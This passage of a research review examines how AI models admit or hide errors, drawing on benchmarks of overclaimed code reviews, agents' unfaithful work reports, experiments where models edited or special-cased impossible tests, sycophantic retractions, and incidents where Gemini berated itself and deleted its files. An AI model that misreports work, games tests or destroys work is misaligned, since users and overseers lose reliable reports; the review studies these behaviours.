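| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 10% |
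| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 4% |
| All models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 20% |

The models' rates ranged from 4% to 41%, which is enough variation for a guilt questionnaire to predict. The small coding jobs in *Low-Cost Assays* mostly did not produce enough. The models also misled in different ways. Whenever Opus 5 failed to mention a gap, it also claimed to have read everything, while Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned without making that claim in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs. Grok therefore ranks as the most honest of the twelve models when only false statements are counted, but fifth when admissions are counted.

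The ranking is only approximate. The commercial models ran in their own companies' software, so the differences between them partly reflect that software. Reporting also varied a lot from job to job, and each model's incomplete runs came from a different mix of jobs. The researchers designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have worsened its results. The sorting was fairly reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim, which doesn't affect the number of admissions.

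Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that honest miscounting was not the main cause of the false claims. An agent that had opened 175 of 221 files might lose track and believe it had finished, but if such mistakes were the main cause, false claims should become much rarer as the share of unread material grows.

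That still doesn't show an intention to deceive. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound complete without checking whether the work was done, so models learn to write them. This explanation fits another of their observations. They gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, and in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. These reports described the proof and the review that a reader would expect. A model that habitually writes the expected report could mislead its user without any tendency to hide what it did wrong.

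The false claims mattered because the researchers had planted serious defects in the files. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of the defects, while runs that touched every file missed 32.4%. Runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to find. A user who reads an admission therefore knows that someone still needs to check the rest, though the admission is not a sign of better work.

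Getting agents to complete more reviews didn't make them more honest about the incomplete ones either. Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, either requiring the agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents or forbidding it. Requiring delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

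Leaving files unread is also closer to taking a shortcut than to breaking a test by accident. A model might readily admit an accident but conceal a shortcut, so its admission rate on OverclaimBench may not predict its rate on the leap-year test.

### False reports in ordinary work

OverclaimBench uses tasks that researchers designed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* instead examines conversations between developers and agents doing real work. In a random sample of 435 work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support.

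The researchers classified 339 such claims from a separate collection. The most common kind, at 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that missing database tables would now be created, although its routine discarded every instruction to create them. Another pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A third created four to-do files but reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. Nothing in these examples suggests that the agents knew they were wrong. The 37% figure therefore measures how often a report contains an unreliable claim, and the rate of concealment must be lower.

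The 339 claims came only from conversations in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had then conceded. Errors that no user spotted are missing, and so are cases where the agent stood by a false claim, which would reveal the most about concealment. The concessions don't count as error admissions, because they came after the user had caught the error. By then the user had work to do: resolving a disputed claim took 4.3 more user turns on average and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. (The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.6 minutes.)

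The researchers also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked GPT-6 Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. A tool like this could check far more reports than people can read, but it would measure only their accuracy, so a researcher would still have to work out what the agent knew.

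### How one sentence changes what a model reports

In a small pilot, Ghosh (2026, *Truthgate*) had Qwen3.5-4B repair code whose tests contradicted each other, so no correct program could pass them all. The model then submitted "done" or "not done" with a written report. Ghosh tried three versions of the instructions, with 12 runs each.

| Instructions | "Not done" | "Done", problem disclosed | "Done", problem hidden |
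|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on editing the tests | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Ban on editing, plus "If the tests cannot all pass, say so" | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Same ban without that sentence; half the runs added pressure to finish | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The model hid no failures in 36 runs, which suggests that its true rate of hiding them on these tasks is below about 8%. But the way it reported failure changed with the instructions. It called every job unfinished when the instructions included the sentence, but without it, the model called four of the twelve jobs done and explained the problem in the report. Two of those four runs had no added pressure. The evidence for this effect is weak because there were so few runs. By an exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

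The pilot also shows why researchers have to read the reports. In nine runs under the first set of instructions, the model edited the contradictory test and submitted "done". A researcher who looked only at those actions would count nine lies, but all nine reports mentioned the edit. In one, the model wrote that it had "fixed a typo in the regression test". That is a generous description of changing a test that the code couldn't pass, so a stricter judge might decide that the model disclosed the edit but didn't describe it accurately.

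Ghosh found a sharper contrast in larger experiments with Claude models. On programming tasks with impossible tests, the models sometimes cheated by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. When Ghosh asked for a final report covering anything the user should know, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheating runs. Before that request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs. In most of those runs they had written no visible text, and the task ended as soon as the tests passed, so they had little occasion to mention it. A researcher could therefore record an admission rate of 0% or 100% for these two models, depending on whether the task included a report.

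Instructions can also change how often a model cheats, and so how much there is to admit. On 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times under the basic prompt, 6 times when Ghosh added "This session is recorded", and once when he told it not to special-case tests.

This sensitivity matters to anyone who wants to infer a disposition, because a rate measured under one prompt describes the model and the prompt together. Suppose that two invented models behave as follows:

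| | Admits when told to report problems | Admits without that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90% | 20% |
| Model Q | 70% | 50% |

P looks more honest under one prompt and Q under the other, so a guilt score that correctly predicted one ranking would be wrong about the other. People also report more mistakes when an employer tells them to, so a model that responds to instructions may still have a disposition to admit errors. But if that disposition is lasting, the model should keep roughly the same rank among other models under a range of ordinary prompts. A study that uses only one prompt can't check this.

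A model's tendency to admit failure may change when it is retrained. Feng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times, changing only the random seed. The share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Its use of the phrase "Thanks for the question" varied just as widely when training included the phrase without any rule about when to use it. In these models, admitting failure looks more like a habit that training left loosely fixed than a product of character. Results may differ for larger models and real work, and some other families of small models varied less. Still, a researcher should give the questionnaire and the behavioural test to exactly the same version of a model.

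### Whether apology goes with repair

Counting apologies would be easier than checking reports against logs. Guilt in people is associated with both apologising and making amends, so a model's apology might indicate that it will also repair the error.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They paired each of four models with a copy of itself and told the two copies how they had supposedly just played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and then chose its next move.

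Whether an apology predicted cooperation depended on the model. After Claude Opus 4.8 defected against a cooperating partner, it cooperated next time in about 73% of the cases where it apologised and 41% of those where it didn't. After both players defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often when it apologised (49%) than when it didn't (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised for defecting against a cooperator, and then almost always cooperated.

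In a second experiment, an apologising model could also take on some of its partner's penalty points as compensation. The table shows what happened after a model defected against a cooperating partner.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Cooperated next, after compensating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 36% |

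Mistral always paid when it apologised, but it defected again in 40% of cases. Gemini usually apologised without paying, yet it cooperated every time. So even an apology with payment predicted a model's next move poorly unless one knew which model it was.

Some of the mismatch may come from confusion rather than insincerity. In several messages, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting. The models also chose when to apologise, so we can't conclude from the results that apologising caused anything. The defections were part of a story the researchers supplied, so the experiment is closer to a questionnaire than to a test with real errors.

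Both players already knew who had defected, so they learned nothing from the apologies. A user who doesn't know that the leap-year test is broken would learn nothing from "Sorry for any inconvenience". A measure of admission should therefore record which error the agent named, not how sorry it sounded.

### Counting confessions to errors that never happened

If a test of admission includes only sessions with an error, a model that ends every session with "I broke something" would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses how to test people's use of AI, describes the same weakness in tests of error-catching, where a test "that scores only hits rewards suspicion".

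*Signal detection theory* deals with this by combining two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of sessions with an error in which the model admits it. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sessions without an error in which the model confesses to one anyway. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

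$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how well the model's confessions distinguish sessions with an error from sessions without one. The *criterion*, $c$, measures how much evidence the model needs before it confesses, and a negative value means it confesses readily.

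Suppose that two models each work through 100 sessions in which they make an error and 100 in which they don't.

| | Admits a real error | Confesses falsely | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Model B | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

For model A, $z(0.80) = 0.84$ and $z(0.40) = -0.25$, so $d'$ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. For model B, $z(0.60) = 0.25$ and $z(0.05) = -1.64$, so $d'$ is about 1.9.

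Model A admits more of its errors, and a test without error-free sessions would rank it as more honest. But A's confessions carry less information. If errors occur in 10% of sessions, in 1,000 sessions A will confess 440 times and be right 80 times (18%), while B will confess 105 times and be right 60 times (57%). Because more than four in five of A's confessions are false, a user may well stop reading them.

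Model B leaves 40 of its 100 errors unreported, twice as many as A, which could be unacceptable where errors are dangerous. By the formulas, if each model's sensitivity stayed the same, B would admit 95 of its 100 errors at A's false-alarm rate of 40%, while A would admit only 29 at B's rate of 5%.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a model judges damage to buildings, notes that lowering the criterion raises hits and false alarms together, with no change in the underlying evidence. Strongly self-blaming models might likewise have a lower criterion, confessing more often whether or not they had done anything wrong. Guilt scores would then correlate with raw admission rates, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that guilt makes models honest. Correlating guilt scores with sensitivity ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$) separately would expose the mistake.

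The two numbers don't show whether a model failed to notice an error or noticed it and hid it. If neither model ever confesses falsely, one that notices half its errors and reports all of those will get the same scores as one that notices every error and hides half. The researcher therefore still needs to limit the test to errors whose evidence reached the model. (When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, $z$ is infinite, so *FearCaut-Qwen* adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 0 false confessions in 100 sessions into 0.5 in 101.)

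Existing studies rarely provide both rates. OverclaimBench automatically classified runs that touched every file, without checking whether their reports mentioned gaps that didn't exist. Zeng and colleagues come closer, because they had a model classify 2,157 final reports on steps that had passed or failed hidden tests. Agents named a specific problem in 26% of failed steps and at most 27% of passed steps, since in the other 73% they reported completion and named no shortcoming. The agents may therefore barely have distinguished failure from success, probably largely because the tests were hidden and they didn't notice their failures.

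Claude Opus 5.5 named problems in 68% of its failed steps, far more than the average. Of the steps it reported as complete with no shortcomings, 26% had failed, compared with 43% of its steps overall, so its reports were informative. But these figures also imply that at least a quarter of the steps it passed probably lacked such a clean report. Some of the problems it named in those steps may have been real ones that the hidden tests didn't cover, so they can't all count as false alarms.

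A study designed for the purpose would need error-free sessions that could still lead a model to confess to an error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones. For a coding agent, the equivalent could be a leap-year test that was already failing before the agent's first edit. The accurate report is that the failure predates the agent's work, so an agent that takes the blame has produced a false alarm.

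## Measuring false confessions, excessive apology and loops of self-criticism

A model overcorrects when it takes the blame for a test that was already failing. Other kinds of overcorrection are excessive reactions to a real error. Researchers need to score each kind separately, because a model can apologise at length without changing its answer, or apologise once and then delete a day's work.

| Behaviour | How to score it | A proportionate response |
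|---|---|---|
| Retracting a correct answer | Share of correct answers withdrawn after a challenge that contains no evidence, minus the share withdrawn when the user simply asks again | "I rechecked. 2100 isn't a leap year, because it divides by 100 but not by 400." |
| Apologising beyond the size of the error | Strength of the apology (0 to 3) minus severity of the error (0 to 3), counting only positive differences | "Sorry, my rewrite broke the leap-year test. I've fixed it, and all the tests pass." |
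| Escalating self-criticism | Average rise per reply in statements that condemn the model itself, while the feedback stays equally harsh | "That fix failed too. All three assumed the parser was wrong, so I'll check the time zones next." |
| Discarding sound work | Share of working files that the agent deletes or reverts without being asked and without needing to | "I've reverted the date function. The other six files pass their tests, so I left them alone." |

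Raters should judge an error's severity from the log without seeing the apology, since a grovelling reply could make the error look worse. To score how much good work an agent discarded, the researcher can restore the deleted files from a copy and test them. An agent that reverts only its own broken edit should score zero on this measure.

### Challenging a correct answer

In the basic retraction experiment, a researcher asks a model a question with a known answer and, if the model gets it right, replies "Are you sure?" In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their answers after this challenge.

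Later models vary far more than that average suggests. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then challenged each answer in two separate conversations.

| Model | Correct answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Correct answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 6 of 67 (9%) |
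| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 10 of 69 (14%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 12 of 127 (9%) |

GPT-5.2 gave up correct answers more often after a question than after a flat contradiction, while Claude did the reverse. If a study used only one of these challenges, its ranking of the two models would be wrong for the other challenge.

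Saadat and Nemzer marked second replies only as correct or incorrect. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also has a category for *abandonment*, in which the model drops its answer without committing to another. A Llama model did this in 8.2% of episodes and a Qwen model in 1.4%. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) warns that counting abandonment as capitulation can reverse a comparison. Both studies leave abandonment out of their main count, which makes sense for measuring agreement with the user. A measure of false confession should report it separately, because the model has still withdrawn a correct answer.

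Some answers would change even without a challenge, so Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without the challenging line on eleven commercial models. On everyday moral questions, a mild challenge that named no alternative raised the rate of changed verdicts by 21.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.2 for Sonnet 4.6, 4.7 for GPT-5 mini and 4.0 for Sonnet 5. The rate for Claude Opus 5 didn't change. When the user stated the opposite opinion instead, the rate rose by 38.1 points for GPT-5 mini and 25.5 for Sonnet 5. The ranking of models by how much their verdicts changed therefore depended on which kind of challenge was used.

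Huang and Zhang didn't treat either verdict on the moral questions as correct, but they also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell a correction from a false retraction. Under pressure, Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation, and it withdrew wrong answers much more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without showing work, and when the user stated the opposite opinion, it withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones.

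Whether a challenge helps overall depends on both kinds of change. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

where $a$ is the accuracy before the challenge, $c$ is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers that it loses. Lee challenged the small open model Qwen3-4B and limited its reply to 96 tokens (word fragments). It corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and lost 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and lost 13.6%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so the longer replies raised accuracy by $0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136$, or 5.7 points. A researcher who reported only lost answers would conclude that the longer replies made the model worse.

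*Not One Belief* (2026), however, reports that empty challenges turned correct answers into wrong ones but did not correct wrong answers. The benefit Lee found may therefore not extend to other models or set-ups.

### Deference or self-blame

A model that withdraws a correct answer may be deferring to the user rather than blaming itself. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added false claims to factual questions that four commercial models could otherwise answer correctly. The models often adopted the claim even when they had not yet answered and so had no error of their own to regret. They followed an apparently credible source more often than the user. The user's false belief also affected their answers by a similar amount whether they were told the answer would be seen by the user or only by a private grader.

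The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to give too much weight to claims in the conversation. That tendency can be useful, and a model without it may just be stubborn. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, but it also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, including when the source was right. Sonnet 5's figures were 78% and 98%.

In Huang and Zhang's tests, insults had less effect on the models than any of the civil challenges did. This is weak evidence against shame as the explanation for retracted answers, because shame might be expected to produce more retractions after insults than after polite doubt.

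A better control would vary whose answer the user challenges. The same correct answer could appear as the model's own or as another assistant's, followed by the same "Are you sure?" Suppose a model withdraws its own correct answer 40% of the time. If it also rejects the other assistant's answer 40% of the time, deference is enough to explain both rates. If it rejects the other assistant's answer only 15% of the time, the extra 25 points must be related to the answer being its own, and self-blame is one possible explanation.

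Changing who expresses the doubt isn't enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) includes challenges such as "Someone thinks that answer is wrong", but the answer being questioned is still the model's own.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come closer to the right control in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They gave models advice attributed to another language model, and either showed or hid the model's original answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the original was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing its own answer made the model less likely to change it, the opposite of what we would expect from self-blame. However, the study hid the answer rather than crediting it to someone else, and a user's accusation might affect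 models differently from advice with a stated accuracy.

### Apologies that concede nothing

An apology is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. About 33% of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. Replies without an apology kept it only slightly more often, at 68%.

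Stronger wording of the same criticism also drew more apologies, from 22.5% after mild challenges to 42.4% after strong ones. About 96% of the original answers to the factual questions were correct, so most apologies there probably followed correct answers. An unnecessary apology can keep the correct answer, as in "Sorry for the confusion, but 2100 isn't a leap year." It is also a false confession if the model admits an error it didn't make, as in "Sorry, I was wrong, 2100 is a leap year." Lee similarly found that OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but gave up only about 20% of its correct answers.

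Counting the word "sorry" would also confuse sympathy with confession. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) includes an exchange in which a user told Microsoft Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and asked what the topic had been. It had no record of the answer in that conversation, and it didn't say it had made a mistake.

Detecting an explicit apology is fairly easy. Alnasser and colleagues' automated judge agreed with a human on 97% of 320 replies. Rating whether an apology is too strong for the damage is harder, and a researcher would need to check those ratings separately.

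### Gemini calls itself a disgrace

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* collects reports from June to early August 2025 of Google's Gemini repeatedly condemning itself during difficult tasks. Cook's *Self-loathing AI* reproduces a screenshot in which Gemini wrote that "the code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool". It said it was deleting the whole project and recommended finding a more competent assistant. The message combines externalisation (blaming the code and the test) with a judgement on the self that resembles shame. According to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, Gemini then deleted the code files it had created. If any of them worked, it also discarded sound work.

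PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes what happened when another user left Gemini to debug a compiler. Gemini began hopefully, but two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool". Its comments became gloomier over more than 20 further attempts, until it wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row. The user had stepped away, so failed attempts at the task were apparently enough to cause the escalation, without a person there to keep rejecting the work.

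On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called Gemini's loops of self-criticism an "annoying infinite looping bug". Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini’s endless self-criticism* cites an Ars Technica report that the problem affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates to address it.

A looping bug could explain the 86 repetitions, but not why the repeated sentence was about disgrace or why the comments had been getting gloomier long before they began to repeat. The 1% figure covers all traffic, most of which presumably isn't hours of failed debugging, so the rate in long debugging sessions could have been much higher. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that Gemini, when asked about the episodes, answered that it had no feelings and attributed them to a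 looping bug. Gemini also mentioned news coverage of the bug, so its answer adds little to Google's explanation.

### Rejecting every answer

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, produced similar behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave nine models a task and rejected every answer, whether or not it was correct. Their tests fell into five groups:

- impossible number puzzles, with two neutral rejections such as "No, that's not right. Try again."
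- the same kind of puzzle with aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic rejections
- the same kind of puzzle with seven neutral rejections, making eight turns in all
- simple factual or opinion questions, such as the capital of France, with two neutral rejections
- ordinary requests from a public collection of chats, with four neutral rejections

One puzzle was to make 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step. The prompt falsely stated that a solution existed.

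The researchers collected 4,000 responses per model. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most negative emotional expression in each response and rated it from 0 to 10. Long or repeated attempts didn't count unless the model used openly frustrated, angry or distressed language. A score of 5 or more counted as highly negative. When GPT-5-mini rescored 260 responses, 78% of its ratings were within one point of Claude's.

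In the eight-turn test, over 70% of runs with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, were highly negative. The figure was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. In one reply it called its performance "absolutely abysmal", and in another it lapsed into capital letters and crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself heavily but remained coherent.

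Some of the highest scores for other models look like judging errors. An OLMo reply about text settings scored 5, apparently because it contained the phrase "unbearable text mode". Errors like this would raise the other models' distress scores, so they don't explain Gemma's lead.

Two further experiments help to explain the escalation. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral words such as "Continue", Gemma's scores stayed flat, even on impossible puzzles. When they kept the rejections but hid Gemma's earlier replies, about 14% of puzzle responses were highly negative by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the normal set-up. Both the rejections and Gemma's own replies contributed, because each despairing reply became part of the text that the model continued. Cook similarly suggests that Gemini, as a system that predicts text, may continue criticising itself once it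 has started.

### Where the distress comes from

Soligo and colleagues trace Gemma's behaviour to post-training. They paraphrased the openings of Gemma's distressed responses and had several models continue them. The pretrained-only versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed broadly similar levels of frustration. Post-training lowered those levels in Qwen and OLMo but raised them in Gemma. Given neutral openings to puzzle answers, Gemma became highly negative in 2% of continuations before post-training and 6% after it. The researchers had no access to Google's training data or intermediate versions of the model, so they couldn't tell which part of post-training was responsible.

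Reassuring prompts helped only partly. Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible would count as a win, cut its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses were still highly negative. Training the model to imitate 650 calm responses did not work, and one version of the training made it slightly more emotional.

*Direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour one of two alternative replies, was the method that worked. The researchers paired 280 frustrated puzzle responses with calm ones and trained Gemma on them once. Highly negative responses fell from 35% to 0.3% on average across the tests, including those without puzzles. Scores on benchmarks of mathematics, science, reasoning, common misconceptions and emotional understanding did not fall.

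The training was better at preventing spirals than at stopping ones that had already begun. When the researchers had the trained model continue a partly written, extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations were still highly negative, about the same as for Gemma before post-training.

A model could also learn to hide its distress while still acting on it. The researchers found some evidence against this in Gemma. Their measure of emotion in the model's middle layers also fell. Training only layers 30 to 35 worked almost as well as training all of them, but training only the layers from 40 onwards did not. This suggests that the training changed more than the final choice of words. The researchers still warn that the same training might hide emotions in more capable models.

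None of the benchmarks measured whether the calmer model was more honest about its errors. In its most negative puzzle reply, the model wrote "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" and kept looking for a solution that didn't exist. The reply is more pleasant to read than a breakdown, but it doesn't mention that the puzzle might be impossible.

### Whether frustration is self-blame

The frustration score measures negative emotion in general, not just self-blame, so an angry response could score higher than a guilty one. The judge's instructions give "what the hell is going on, this is ridiculous, get me out of here" as an example of a 7 or 8, although it blames nobody. A response that apologized for "repeatedly failing to find the correct solution" scored only 1 or 2, although it took responsibility for a specific failure.

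Gemma and Gemini's responses include a lot of self-criticism. Words such as "struggling" and "myself" were unusually common in Gemma's most frustrated responses, while "unacceptable" and "inexcusable" were more typical of Gemini. Nobody has compared this language with shame inventory scores on the same version of Gemini. Gemini 3.0 Pro's maximum score on the inventory comes from a newer model than the ones Soligo and colleagues tested. In a separate test, an automated interviewer tried to upset the models, and the researchers scored the conversations for anger, fear, depression and frustration, but not for guilt or shame.

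Researchers could measure self-blame from the same transcripts by labelling each statement as a judgement on the act, a judgement on the self, blame of something else, or distress without blame. They should also separate the puzzles from the factual questions. A model that can't solve an impossible puzzle has failed to produce a valid answer, though it may be wrong to blame its own ability, but if it apologises for saying that Paris is the capital of France, it has made no mistake.

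## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does after an error

Nobody seems to have tested whether a guilt or shame score predicts how a language model handles its own errors. Searches of arXiv, where most research on language models first appears, found no such study, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest is an arithmetic-puzzle experiment by Feng and colleagues, who measured how often small models admitted failure but gave them no questionnaire. Other researchers have compared scores for traits such as agreeableness and sexism with other kinds of behaviour, and most found little or no relation.

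### Personality scores and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested twelve models that developers had post-trained to follow instructions, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models filled in one questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. They answered every item 27 times, under three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. They also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

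- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Stereotyping.** It matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** It answers factual questions, half of them about invented things, and rates its confidence once when answering and again on review.
- **Sycophancy.** It answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion attached.

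Research on people suggests whether most associations between a trait and a task should be positive or negative. For instance, agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

If the traits were unrelated to behaviour, only about 5% of links should reach significance at the usual threshold. The observed 24% suggests that the scores carried some information, although repeated runs of one model can make a link look more certain than it is. However, the human pattern did not appear. If the same holds for guilt, a developer couldn't use the finding that guilt-prone people make fewer unethical decisions to decide whether to prefer a model with a high or low guilt score.

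Larger models did somewhat better. The links went in the same direction as in humans 43–50% of the time for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters. Only the 82% figure was reliably above 50%. With twelve models, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would reach that threshold by luck, so the result needs repeating. But the highest figures all came from large models, and all twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may show a stronger relation.

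Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so each percentage depends on whether a model conformed more in the runs where it described itself as more agreeable. A developer would instead ask whether models that describe themselves as more agreeable conform more than other models do. A pattern within one model may not hold between models, just as a typist makes more mistakes when hurrying, even though fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones.

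The honesty task measures *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and whether the two confidence ratings agree. It doesn't measure whether a model admits errors. When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 60% confidence, 60% of them are correct. Such a model could still break the leap-year test, see the failure and leave it out of its report.

In a further experiment, Han and colleagues told the models to adopt an agreeable persona and tested whether they could detect the persona from the models' scores. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (β = 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03 (β = 0.03), which was not significant. The sycophancy result comes from one wording of the persona. Across three wordings, the coefficient ranged from −0.05 to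 0.32 and was significant for at least one, so the persona may have changed behaviour a little. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise raised self-regulation scores without reliably changing how many risks the models took.

### Matching the questionnaire to the behaviour

Broad personality traits may predict any particular act poorly. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) therefore chose narrower traits and tasks that matched them more closely.

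| Trait | Questionnaire | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users in ten US cities |
| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Give advice on 227 moral dilemmas |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Across 17 models, sexism scores correlated 0.47 with racism scores, and hostile sexism correlated −0.37 with concern for fairness. But none of the scores predicted behaviour in the 16 models that could do the tasks. Morality scores correlated negatively or weakly positively with behaviour, and sexism and racism scores correlated negatively. Models with lower racism scores tended to show a larger gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and to Black users.

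A developer who chose a model by its racism score could therefore have picked one of the more biased ones. The same could happen with guilt scores. Even if models that scored higher on guilt consistently scored lower on excusing wrongdoing, that would only show a relationship between two questionnaires.

Model capability could explain the negative correlation for racism, even if denying prejudice doesn't make a model prejudiced. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire and show a larger gap. They may be better at spotting the acceptable answer to a question about race, and may also know more about which neighbourhoods are rich and who lives there. A study of guilt scores has the same problem, because a more capable coding agent may give more polished questionnaire answers and also notice more of its own errors.

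Jung and colleagues' behavioural measure of sexism counted words that research associates with letters about men or women, such as "confident" and "caring". Their published list of "communal" words, which are stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", two letters that differed only in their pronouns would count as sexist. The models' overall sexism scores also ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, where 1 means no difference between the letters. A sexism questionnaire could hardly have predicted such small differences, part of which came from pronouns. Scores on the racism task varied more, from 0.01 to 3.21, so this objection applies less to that task.

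### Obvious items and disguised ones

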